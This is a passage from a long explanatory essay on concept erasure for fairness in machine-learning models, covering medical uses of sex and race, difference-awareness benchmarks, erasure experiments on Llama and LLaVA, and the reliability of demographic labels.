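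People who hold either position have reason to object to the eraser in the hiring example. When the vector includes a pronoun, the eraser leaves a woman and a man with identical records 6 points apart. That is hard to reconcile with anticlassification, even though nobody enters the applicant's gender. When the vector contains only courses and career gaps, the women who have taken the most engineering courses and never left work lose part of their advantage over people with long gaps, some of whom are men. Someone who wants more women in engineering would have little reason to choose that result.

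## When a model needs group information to serve or protect people

Erasure can also remove information a model needs to perform its task well. Doctors, moderators, employers and translators have tasks that depend on someone's sex, religion or race.

### Four kinds of need

The meaning of some medical test results depends on the patient's sex. Doctors estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. Women have less muscle on average, so the equation recommended in the United States since 2021 includes sex as well as age. For a 50-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, it gives a filtration rate of 74 for a man and 55 for a woman. A rate below 60 is a sign of chronic kidney disease, so only the woman would need follow-up for this result.

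Leaving sex out of the equation would give both patients the same estimate, but LEACE could shift their creatinine values in opposite directions. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, with average creatinine levels of 1.1 and 0.9. If the rest of the record reveals the patient's sex, LEACE changes the man's level from 1.2 to 1.1 and the woman's from 1.2 to 1.3. The direction is right because the woman's kidneys are weaker, but the size of the change depends only on the sample averages. If the men in the sample had more kidney disease, LEACE would hide that too.

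In content moderation, the harm a comment does can depend on whom it targets. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) treat a joke about people who take out loans to buy food as more harmful when it is about Africans than about Europeans, because they hold that repeating a stereotype does more damage. Relative harm matters because moderators usually have to decide how urgently to escalate a comment and whether a person should look at it, as well as whether to remove it. Erasing references to identity might stop a classifier from penalising every comment that contains the word "gay", but it would also hide whom an abusive comment is aimed at.

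Moderators need information about the speaker to judge reclaimed slurs. Members of a group sometimes use a slur among themselves as an ordinary or even affectionate word, and a moderator who doesn't know who is speaking may punish the people a rule against slurs is meant to protect. Wang and colleagues mention this case but do not test it.

The law sometimes requires an employer to treat people differently. Wang and colleagues describe a clothing shop that bans headwear. The shop may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap to an interview, but American law requires it to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab. A model that cannot distinguish religious dress from other clothing will get one of these cases wrong. Disability raises the same problem, since an employer who doesn't know that an applicant is blind can't offer her a test that works with a screen reader.

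Finally, gender may be part of what a text means. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) gives the example "Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize?", which a model can't answer without the concept of a woman. Translators into German have to choose between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" for a doctor, and a chatbot should keep using the pronouns a user has asked for.

### Race in kidney and cancer medicine

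Using race is more contested than using sex. The equation for estimating kidney function used to include race, and Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) describe its removal in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. The first widely used version, from 1999, raised the estimate for every Black patient by 21%, and a later one raised it by 16%. The justification was that Black people have more muscle on average, which Obayemi and colleagues call a misconception.

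The increase could delay a transplant. American doctors can generally refer patients for a kidney transplant once their filtration rate falls below 20. If the equation gave 18 without the race term, the 16% increase raised the result to almost 21, so a Black patient had to get sicker before qualifying.

In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended removing race from the equation used to estimate kidney function. The national transplant network required the change from July 2022, and from January 2023 it made transplant centres look for Black patients who should have joined the waiting list sooner. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, 109 of 274 candidates regained waiting time, an average of 2.7 years each. Another 104 gained nothing because the centre could not find the blood tests that would have qualified them. According to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race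 Bias Claims Can't Proceed*, the United Network for Organ Sharing is trying to get out of a proposed class action over the delays, arguing that its policy did not specify how to calculate kidney function scores.

The equation's developers tested three versions against directly measured kidney function in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error, in the same units as the filtration rates above.

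| Version | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| With the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Race term deleted, the rest unchanged | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function, but the equation refitted without race, which the United States adopted, underestimates it by about as much. The difference in error between Black patients and other patients grew from 3.2 to 7.6. Including race therefore made the estimates more similar in accuracy across the two groups, whether or not the explanation about muscle is correct.

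Deleting the race term without refitting the equation is the least accurate option for Black patients. A meta-analysis, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, also found its largest underestimate with that version. European laboratories still use it, which preserves accuracy for patients who are not Black. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney testing in diabetes, reports that the laboratories' federation kept the 2009 equation without a separate value for Black patients, because fewer Black people live in Europe.

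An underestimate of kidney function can help a patient by bringing a transplant referral forward, but it can also harm the same patient by leading doctors to reduce or withhold chemotherapy. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation by Casal and colleagues with 340 Black patients and ten cancer drugs. When they deleted the race term, the number of patients who would have been refused a drug or given an adjusted dose rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. They did not refit the equation after deleting the term, so the effect of the current American equation is probably smaller.

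International kidney guidelines nevertheless reject the race term, describing race as "not a biological variable but a social construct" (quoted in Pharmacy Times, 2026). A single category for Black patients also ignores the differences among them. Equations can instead leave out race and add a second blood marker, cystatin C. These equations are more accurate than those based on creatinine alone and have smaller differences between the groups.

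KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of other specialties have moved away from race-based tools. American guidelines for high blood pressure recommended different treatment for Black patients until 2025. Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) notes that this advice rested partly on the idea that salt sensitivity had helped people survive the slave ships.

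The best evidence for keeping group information concerns colorectal cancer. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, followed 77,836 adults in the American South, 69% of them Black. Family history is a known risk factor, but Black participants were less likely to report one (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%), even though they developed the cancer slightly more often. Doctors may not have asked them, or their relatives may never have been diagnosed. A Black patient's report of no known family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk.

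Zink and colleagues compared a model without race to one that included race both as a separate factor and as a modifier of the weight given to family history. The table shows the odds of developing cancer within ten years, other things being equal, relative to a white participant with no known family history, whose odds are set to 1 in each model.

| Model and group | No known family history | Known family history |
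|---|---|---|
| Without race, everyone | 1 | 1.26 |
| With race, white participants | 1 | 1.80 |
| With race, Black participants | 1.38 | 1.40 |

Because the model without race averages across the two groups, it gives family history too little weight for white patients and too much for Black patients. It also underestimates Black patients' risk overall. Of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66.1% were Black under the model without race and 74.4% under the model with it. If that half were offered screening, the model with race would therefore include more Black patients.

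Accuracy improved only slightly, with AUC among Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611. The change in who was flagged reflects both uses of race, so poor family records explain only part of it. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher underlying risk to several causes, including unequal access to screening. They warn that using race can make matters worse when the outcome itself is badly recorded, and they see better data as the lasting remedy.

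Linear erasure would go further than omitting race from the model. It would force a linear score to have the same average in both groups, although 1.5% of the Black and 1.3% of the white participants developed the cancer.

These two cases don't support a general rule for or against using race in medicine. The kidney term delayed treatment for Black patients, while the cancer terms would bring more of them in for screening. People who judge a race term by its effect on access to care can consistently oppose the kidney term and support the cancer terms, but those who object to racial classification itself will reject both.

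### Testing whether models can make distinctions

Wang and colleagues define difference awareness as a model's ability to treat groups differently when the facts or a stated value call for it. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models, 32 rewarded identical treatment, so a model that ignored social groups altogether could get a perfect score on those.

Their own suite has eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Four concern facts, such as which religious groups could claim asylum from a given country. The other four concern values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Half of the 16,000 questions call for a distinction between two groups, and half call for equal treatment. Each question offers either group or "no difference" as an answer, and the researchers compute two scores:

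- **Difference awareness** is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group.
- **Contextual awareness** is the number of those right answers divided by itself plus the number of times the model picked a group when it should have treated both the same.

Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly picks a group on 200 of 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that picked a group on every question, and the right one on those that call for a distinction, would score 1 on difference awareness and 0.5 on contextual awareness.

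Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o had nearly perfect scores on two established fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but were no better at difference awareness.

The researchers then added four published debiasing prompts, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, to three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation now said that neither gender was. The drop was largest on the questions about values.

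These interventions were prompts, which are meant to change a model's behavior but leave its knowledge in place. A model may respond to "be unbiased" by never distinguishing between groups. The result is a reason for developers to be clear about what they mean by debiasing, but it doesn't measure the effects of erasure methods such as LEACE or INLP.

One of the benchmarks about values assumes that a group's underrepresentation in a desirable occupation justifies extra efforts to recruit its members. Someone who rejects affirmative action could score badly without misunderstanding anything. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values they share and not to average scores across benchmarks.

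### Whether the ability is missing or unused

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for the low scores. They argue that models often have this awareness but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. Their remedy is to first ask the model whether group membership is relevant in the situation, and then ask the original question.

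Asking first was tested on ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna, and on the four benchmarks about values. It gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The alternatives included a prompt with worked examples from the same benchmark.

Part of this gain came from distinguishing between groups on almost every question. On the affirmative-action benchmark, GPT-5.6-Luna's difference awareness rose from 76.8% to 89.7%. But it also picked a group in about 860 of the 1,000 questions that called for equal treatment, up from about 560, and its accuracy over all 2,000 questions fell from 60.4% to 51.9%. On the benchmark about harmful statements, its accuracy rose from 59.5% to 68.9%, which is much better evidence that the model had an ability it had not been using.

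It is less clear that the first question helps. When Zhang and colleagues supplied its answer themselves, results on two of the four benchmarks were much the same whether that answer was right or wrong.

The researchers also looked for this ability inside seven open models. For each affirmative-action question, they told the model either that a distinction was warranted or that it wasn't, and found the neurons whose activity differed most between the two. Switching off 100 such neurons in each layer reduced difference awareness by 17% on average, or about 14 percentage points. Switching off random neurons reduced it by 1.4 points. This suggests that the models have some internal mechanism for drawing distinctions. We can't infer much from it about erasing race, because the researchers selected the neurons for their role in whether the model draws a distinction, not for containing information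 about anyone's group.

### Direct tests of erasure

Limisiewicz and colleagues used LEACE, a concept eraser, to edit the middle and upper layers of three Llama models so that the layers' output no longer covaried with gender stereotypes. They fitted it on sentences such as "The salesperson laughed because", using 219 professions that have a gender stereotype but no gender in their meaning, and did not use words like "king" and "queen".

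They then measured how much the models' choice between "he" and "she" depended on the stereotype attached to a new word and how much on its factual gender:

P("he") − P("she") = a × stereotype + b × factual gender + constant.

A factual gender of 1 means that a word is male by definition, and −1 means that it is female. Ideally, erasure would reduce *a* to nearly zero and leave *b* unchanged.

| Model | a before | a after LEACE | a after dual method | b before | b after LEACE | b after dual method |
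|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.098 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.159 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0.209 |

LEACE reduced the influence of stereotypes by 50% to 68%, but it also reduced the influence of factual gender by 45% to 53%. The models became less likely to use "he" after "salesperson", but also after "king", where "he" is correct.

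Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that LEACE would remove the stereotype signal without affecting factual gender if the two signals lay in perpendicular directions and were independent given the vector. They consider this unlikely in real models, and their results support this view. Their dual method therefore compares how strongly each direction is associated with the two signals and keeps some directions that matter for factual gender. It preserved more factual gender than LEACE in all three models, but also more of the stereotype.

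In *BioPro*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in models that describe photographs. A good caption should say "woman" when the picture clearly shows one and "person" when it shows a distant figure from behind. They identified the directions that represent gender by comparing the vectors for thousands of pairs of artificial images that differed only in the person's gender. They then removed those directions, either from every photograph or only from those where the gender signal was weak. The table shows how many captions contained a gendered word.

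| Model | Directions removed from | Gender unclear | Gender clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | No photographs | 36.2% | 80.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Every photograph | 20.3% | 61.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Weak signals only | 23.0% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | No photographs | 15.9% | 72.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Every photograph | 11.3% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Weak signals only | 12.3% | 64.1% |

For LLaVA-NeXT, removing gender from every photograph prevented gendered guesses in fewer than 5% of the unclear pictures and removed gendered words from 17% of the captions where gender was clearly visible. Removing gender selectively roughly halved that loss. However, the selective method treats a strong gender signal as a sign that gender is visible, so it may fail to correct a model that confidently takes an indistinct skateboarder for a man.

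Lin and colleagues found a much smaller drawback in models that generate pictures. They applied their method to every prompt and added a step that pushed the results towards a balance of men and women. When a prompt specified a man or a woman, the picture showed the wrong gender only 0.2% of the time. A word in the prompt may be harder to erase by accident than a visual impression.

These experiments are good evidence that an eraser aimed at unwanted gender associations can also remove gender information that should be kept. They do not show how large the loss would be for religion or race, or in a medical or legal task.

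### The risk of stereotyping

A model that keeps group information can also misuse it. The kidney equation and the blood-pressure guidelines built doubtful beliefs about Black bodies into routine care, and both looked like medical knowledge at the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination and can make differences between groups seem fixed and natural. Prompts that encouraged their models to make more distinctions improved difference awareness but worsened contextual awareness, so the models also made distinctions where they shouldn't have.

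Erasing a stereotype from a model also removes the information it needs to recognise that stereotype. Wang and colleagues give the example of the association between women and shopping. Applying it to a particular woman would be harmful, but a model that checks advertisements for sexism needs it. The argument for erasure is strongest when the same vector is also used for a decision that does not need the attribute, because it is hard to tell how a later part of the model will use that information.

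### Between keeping and erasing

One option is to erase an attribute for one task and keep it for others. An employer could remove religion from the copy of an application's vector that goes to the ranking model but leave it in the copy used to schedule interviews, since an interview may need to avoid a holy day. This works when separate programs do the two tasks. If a chatbot ranks applicants and schedules their interviews in the same conversation, there is no obvious point at which to erase religion.

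Another is to erase the attribute from the vector and supply it separately. Let r(x) be the vector after LEACE, and let Z be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A linear model can then use

score = w·r(x) + βZ.

Because both groups have the same average r(x), the difference between their average scores is exactly β. People can see how much weight the group itself carries on average, debate whether that weight is justified, and set β to zero for decisions that should not use group membership. A cancer model like Zink and colleagues' would need another term for how race changes the meaning of family history. The drawback is that the model needs each person's group every time it is used, whereas LEACE alone needs it only for fitting.

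Developers can sometimes replace the attribute with whatever it was standing in for. In kidney testing, cystatin C partly replaces race. In the cancer model, noting whether anyone had asked the patient about relatives might partly replace the attribute, but old records wouldn't include this information.

A model can also leave the choice to the user. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, and Wang and colleagues point to a translation system that offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". This works for a translator who knows which doctor the sentence is about, but not for a hospital that has to decide whom to screen.

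## Choosing the social categories and their labels

The labels given to an eraser may not match the social category they are named after. Suppose someone labels every applicant whose first name ends in "a" as a woman. LEACE will remove the linear traces of that spelling pattern, but the vectors may still encode that Joshua is a man and Margaret is a woman.

### How wrong labels change the result

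Random mistakes do little damage. Suppose a labeler records a share a of the women as men and a share b of the men as women, and the mistakes are unrelated to anything else in the vectors. Then

Cov(X, recorded gender) = (1 − a − b) × Cov(X, true gender).

If 10% of the examples in each of two categories are mislabeled at random as the other, the covariance between the representation and the label shrinks to 80% of its true size but keeps its direction. LEACE uses only the direction, so in a large sample it removes the same thing as it would with perfect labels.

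Mistakes that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared the gender and race reported by 19,924 social science authors with what software guessed from their names. The most popular gender tool was wrong for 4.6% of people overall, but for 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. One reason is that writing Chinese names in Roman letters discards information. For example, a masculine Mandarin name and a feminine one both become "Zhang Wei".

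Suppose Chinese scholars make up a tenth of the women and a tenth of the men, and the software labels everyone else correctly. Chinese scholars would then make up 7.2% of the people labeled as women and 12.6% of those labeled as men. An eraser fitted to these labels would treat signs of being Chinese as weak signs of being a man. It would remove some of that information along with gender, and the average vectors of the actual women and men would still differ slightly.

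Software was less accurate at predicting race. The most accurate of four tools misclassified 14% of the scholars. Its error rate was below 10% for white, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean scholars, but between 55% and 80% for those who were Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern or North African. Among Black scholars, it more often classified correctly those who had a parent with a PhD than those whose parents had not gone to college, so its errors also varied with class.

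Discarding names whose gender is uncertain doesn't solve the problem. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that strict confidence thresholds disproportionately exclude people from Asian countries, which changes whose vectors the eraser learns from.

### Labels in the most-used datasets

The gender labels in the biographies come from the pronouns "he" and "she". De-Arteaga and colleagues think these pronouns are likely to match how people describe themselves, because people usually write their own professional biographies in the third person, but they can't be sure who wrote each one. Some non-binary people also use "he" or "she". Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) surveyed 19 non-binary people for *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* and found that 26.3% used "she" and 15.8% used "he", some of them alongside other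 pronouns. The paper also describes non-binary people who accept "she" at work but use "they" elsewhere. Their professional biographies would probably use "she".

For race, researchers often test erasers on a collection of tweets from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. Nobody asked the 2.8 million users what race they were. The labels came from three steps:

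1. Find the census area, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people, from which each tweet was sent, and average the racial make-up of these areas for each user.
2. Train a model to learn which words go with each of four groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian). It starts from the users' neighbourhood averages, but the words in a message can outweigh them.
3. Keep the users for whom the model attributes at least 80% of their language to the Black category, or to the white one, and less than 5% to the Hispanic and Asian categories combined.

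The resulting label is closer to dialect than to race. Blodgett and colleagues point out that not all African Americans speak African-American English and that some of its speakers are not African American. A Black user who tweets in standard English may end up in the white group or in neither. For this reason, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), which also uses an 80% cut-off, calls the tweets "black-aligned" and "white-aligned". The model's Asian category mostly failed, collecting words from various foreign languages. Its correlation with the Asian share of users' neighbourhoods was only 0.29, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three categories.

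Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018), in *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, provide an indirect check of Blodgett's labels. They asked Twitter users for their race and tried to predict the answers with classifiers trained on Blodgett's data. The better classifier had an AUC of 0.802 for African American users and 0.614 for Asian users, where guessing scores 0.5. A text classifier trained on the survey answers reached 0.870 and 0.781, despite having far fewer users to learn from. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar also cite evidence that speakers of African-American English tend to have lower incomes and less education. An eraser fitted to Blodgett's labels may therefore remove some information about class and leave signs of race that are unrelated to dialect.

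Résumé studies usually signal race with names. Bertrand and Mullainathan took theirs from names given to Black and white babies in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, according to *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013). *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of AI housing recommendations, still uses this list and reports how the names rank within each race by mothers' education. Of its 18 white names, 11 are in the highest quarter and none are in the lowest, while of its 14 Black names, none are in the highest quarter and two are in the lowest. A model that treats the two sets differently may therefore be reacting to class.

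People infer more than race from names. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed 600 names to 4,026 people in the United States. Respondents recognised the intended race 85% of the time for names from their own group and 71% of the time for others. They also assumed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with white names, and were about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone with a Hispanic name was a citizen.

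Language models can be better than people at recognising race from names, but they vary in what else they infer. All four models in *AgentFairBench* (2026) identified the intended race every time. One rated 93% of the Black names lower in social status than the white ones, while another rated none of them lower. Erasure based on the same list of names could therefore remove both race and class from one model but mostly race from another.

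### What a two-value gender label leaves out

Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) read 176 papers on gender bias in language technology for *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*. Of the first batch of 126, collected in 2020, 93.6% considered only men and women, as did 82% of the second batch of 50, from 2020 and 2021. About half the papers in each batch never explained what “gender” meant. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) finds that most work on gender bias still compares cisgender men and women, and that researchers discuss bias against everyone else separately.

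One reason researchers use only two gender categories is that new work has to be compatible with existing datasets. Devinney and colleagues describe a paper that assumed two genders on these grounds and added that it was not rejecting non-binary gender. They reply that the assumption does reject it in practice, whatever the reason.

An eraser fitted to only some categories can leave others identifiable. Suppose the average vectors are (1, 0) for women, (−1, 0) for men and (0, 2) for non-binary people, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. An eraser fitted to women and men removes the first coordinate, which moves both their averages to (0, 0) but leaves the average for non-binary people at (0, 2). A linear predictor can still identify non-binary people, and a hiring model can still give them lower scores.

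Removing the difference between "he" and "she" from word vectors may miss biases against transgender people. Dev and colleagues found that in GloVe, "nurse" was closer to "woman" than to "man" (cosine similarity of 0.746 against 0.616), while "nonbinary" had little similarity to either "nurse" (0.129) or "doctor" (0.037). The bias took another form for "transman", whose closest words included "dishonest" and "careless".

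Adding a third label would make the three averages equal, but Dev and colleagues object to putting all non-binary genders into one category. Such a category can hide differences between the groups in it. If agender people, who have no gender, averaged (0, 4) and genderfluid people, whose gender changes, averaged (0, −4), a category with equal numbers of each would average (0, 0), and an eraser would have nothing to remove.

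Erasure also can't supply something the model never learned. Dev and colleagues gave BERT a sentence containing a person's pronoun and had it fill in the pronoun in the next sentence. It got "he" right 86.1% of the time, "they" 52.1% of the time and the newer pronoun "xe" never. The non-binary people they surveyed named misgendering as a common concern. The survey can identify such harms, but its 19 respondents, 17 of them white, are too few to show how common each harm is.

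### Which meaning of race a label records

In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) argue that race is not a single fixed attribute of a person. Drawing on the sociologist Wendy Roth, they distinguish several dimensions of race, each suited to studying different outcomes.

| Dimension | Usual measurement | Outcomes it suits |
|---|---|---|
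| Racial identity | An open question | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | A box ticked on a form | Population change, rates of illness |
| Observed race | An interviewer's judgement | Discrimination, access to health care |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair texture and similar features | Discrimination, economic inequality |

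These can differ for the same person, and a person's answer can change over time. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which an arrest record or a change in class position affected how people identified themselves.

Recruiters who discriminate act on the race they perceive, so a name that most readers take to be a Black person's can be a good label for studying their behaviour, even if the applicant is white. Lockhart and colleagues likewise recommend name-based labels only for studies of how others see people. An employer checking whether Black applicants receive fewer interviews would do better to ask applicants to classify themselves, where the law allows it. An eraser fitted to labels of perceived race may not remove self-reported race, or vice versa.

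Often nobody knows which dimension a dataset records. One of the best-known disputes in algorithmic fairness concerns a program that predicted whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists who analysed the records, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified the defendants by race.

Benthall and Haynes propose avoiding official racial categories by having an algorithm find "race-like" groups in segregation data. Hanna and colleagues reply that race as people understand it has real effects, and that groups derived from housing patterns might mean little in a study of employment. Such groups would also be a problem for concept erasure, because a court or an applicant could not easily tell who belonged to them.

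### Using an eraser in another decade or country

Official racial and ethnic categories change over time. In the late nineteenth century, the American census used terms such as "quadroon" and "octoroon" for fractions of Black ancestry. Interviewers decided people's race until 1960, when the census began asking people to classify themselves. A federal directive of 1977 defined five groups. A revision in 1997 gave Pacific Islanders their own category, treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity and let people choose more than one race. In 2024 the government merged the questions on race and ethnicity and added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, whom the previous standard had counted as white. An eraser fitted to the older labels is not trained to remove differences between Iranian Americans and other people in the white category.

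Categories also differ between countries. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) note in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that names in South India often indicate caste and that American racial categories make little sense in many places. *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* defines origin by where people or their parents were born, so a Black and a white American with American-born parents have the same origin. In Scotland, poor ethnicity records hid a 68% higher risk from COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers, according to *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research*. A broad "white" category would also have hidden this risk.

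LEACE makes the average vectors equal only for the groups and population it was fitted to. If an employer fits it to American race labels and uses it in Chennai, the vectors may still differ between castes, and a hiring model could use those differences.

An eraser fitted in one country can also make the wrong adjustment in another. According to Gautam and colleagues, Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany. In the earlier hiring example, when the vector contained a clear sign of gender, LEACE left a woman 6 points ahead of a man with the same record. If that sign were the first name, an eraser fitted in Germany would give an Italian man called Andrea the same advantage over an equally qualified man called Marco. The employer therefore has to choose local categories and refit the eraser on data from local people.

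### Differences that appear only when labels are combined

Even accurate labels can miss a difference if each attribute has its own column. Suppose four groups of equal size have these average scores:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| White | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average score is the same for each race and for each gender. The score therefore has zero covariance with both, and erasing race and then gender changes nothing. But if everyone of the same race and gender has that group's average score, and the employer hires people who score above 0.5, it will hire every Black woman and white man and no one else.

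The difference shows up with a four-value label because the four group averages are unequal. LEACE then sets all four averages to 0.5. If the score is the only number in the vector, every score becomes exactly 0.5 and is useless. In a longer vector, LEACE removes only the direction in which the groups differ.

Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, tested combined labels on a hate-speech classifier. They had binary labels for the gender, age, location and race of each tweet's author. They gave INLP either the four separate labels, the 16 full combinations, or all 80 groups defined by one or more of the attributes, such as "women" or "women outside the US". With all 80 groups, standard INLP removes 80 dimensions per round, and performance collapsed after four rounds, so they removed only the main direction in each round.

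Fairness here is measured by how far the true-positive rate for each of the 80 groups is from the overall rate. The table shows the fairest models found with a performance loss of up to 5% or 10% on the validation data. The F-score measures performance on the test data and penalises both missed hate speech and false alarms.

| Labels | Allowed loss | F-score | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
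| No erasure | – | 0.806 | 0.102 | 0.338 |
| Separate | 5% | 0.763 | 0.079 | 0.333 |
| 16 combinations | 5% | 0.785 | 0.083 | 0.312 |
| All 80 groups | 5% | 0.778 | 0.086 | 0.453 |
| Separate | 10% | 0.732 | 0.076 | 0.242 |
| 16 combinations | 10% | 0.736 | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| All 80 groups | 10% | 0.737 | 0.054 | 0.199 |

Combined labels clearly reduced the average gap only when the researchers accepted the larger loss. With the smaller loss, separate labels narrowly had the lowest average gap, and using all 80 groups made the largest gap bigger than it was without erasure. In a second test, on nurses and surgeons from the biographies, the researchers combined gender with whether the person lived in a wealthy country. The choice of labels made little difference there. With a 5% loss, the average gap was 0.087 for separate labels and 0.090 for both kinds of combined label. These figures only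 partly support Subramanian and colleagues' conclusion that combined labels help INLP.

Combining erasers built separately for two categories can also increase bias at their intersection. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) edited word vectors using the sum or average of the gender and race directions, and found more intersectional bias than in the unedited vectors. Its own method, which combines the directions nonlinearly, left the least intersectional bias. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) found relatively few studies of this kind, so the evidence is limited.

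Small groups limit how finely anyone can subdivide a population. Two genders, five races and four age bands make 40 groups. With 2,000 applicants, the groups have 50 members on average, and some may have only ten. The average of ten people's values typically misses the true average by about a third of a standard deviation (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). LEACE makes the sample averages exactly equal, so it also removes differences due to chance. With 40 groups it can remove up to 39 dimensions, and the averages among new applicants will still differ.

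Researchers often leave out small groups. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar dropped 153 multiracial people and 40 who had chosen "Other", because the groups were small and varied.

### The case for coarse categories

Broad categories have practical advantages. American law defines protected classes in broad terms such as race and sex, so an employer facing a discrimination claim will need figures for those classes. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar also give reasons for using census categories: people in the United States know them, earlier studies used them, and census statistics allow comparisons. Broad groups also have enough members for reliable averages.

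Separate labels may also capture most of the harm. Subramanian and colleagues tested another method, which limits the gaps in true-positive rates during training. With separate labels, it had the lowest average gap, or tied for the lowest, in both datasets and at both levels of loss. But on hate speech with the 5% loss, the largest gap was 0.230 with separate labels and 0.135 with all 80 groups, so the coarser labels worked less well for the group treated most differently.

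One compromise is to fit the eraser with broad labels and test the results with finer ones. Testing requires less data per group because it estimates only a rate, such as the share of Filipino women who get an interview, while fitting estimates an average for each of BERT's 768 numbers. With 100 people in a group, the rate's margin of error is at most about ten percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large gap. If there is one, the employer can add that group to the labels without subdividing the others.

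### Testing the choice of labels

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) gives a reason to try more than one set of labels. One of its lists of names for Black men contains Jamal and Darnell but also Ahmad, Mohammad and Omar. An eraser fitted to that list might also remove signs of being Muslim, while one fitted to self-reported race might not.

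An employer can check how much the choice matters as follows:

1. **Check the existing labels.** Ask a sample of people to describe themselves, both in their own words and by choosing from a list. Report how often the labels are wrong for each group, since an overall rate can hide a figure like the 43% for Chinese women.
2. **Relabel the same people under a second scheme.** This could be self-reported race instead of race inferred from names, local categories instead of American ones, or combined labels instead of separate ones.
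3. **Refit the eraser and the hiring model.** Keep the people, the vectors and the number of interviews the same, so that any change comes from the labels. If the two sets of labels differ only by random mistakes, the eraser should remove nearly the same direction and few decisions should change.
4. **Compare who gains and who loses.** Suppose there are 1,000 applicants for 200 interviews, and the second scheme replaces 25 of the people selected. If 15 of the 25 who lose their interviews are Filipino, in a pool that is 4% Filipino, the employer has to find out why before using either scheme.
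5. **Probe each set of erased vectors for the other scheme's labels.** If a linear probe can still recover self-reported race after the employer has erased race as inferred from names, the employer should not describe the vectors as free of race.

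## Choosing which words should lose their gender association

Erasing gender from word vectors requires labels for words instead of people, so someone has to decide which words keep their gender association, as "mother" should, and which lose it, as "nurse" might. Researchers first faced this choice with static embeddings such as GloVe, which have one fixed vector per word. Most of the results below come from these older embeddings, but the same choice arises with current language models.

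### The original method

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, edited a public set of word vectors learned from Google News articles. Their method has five steps:

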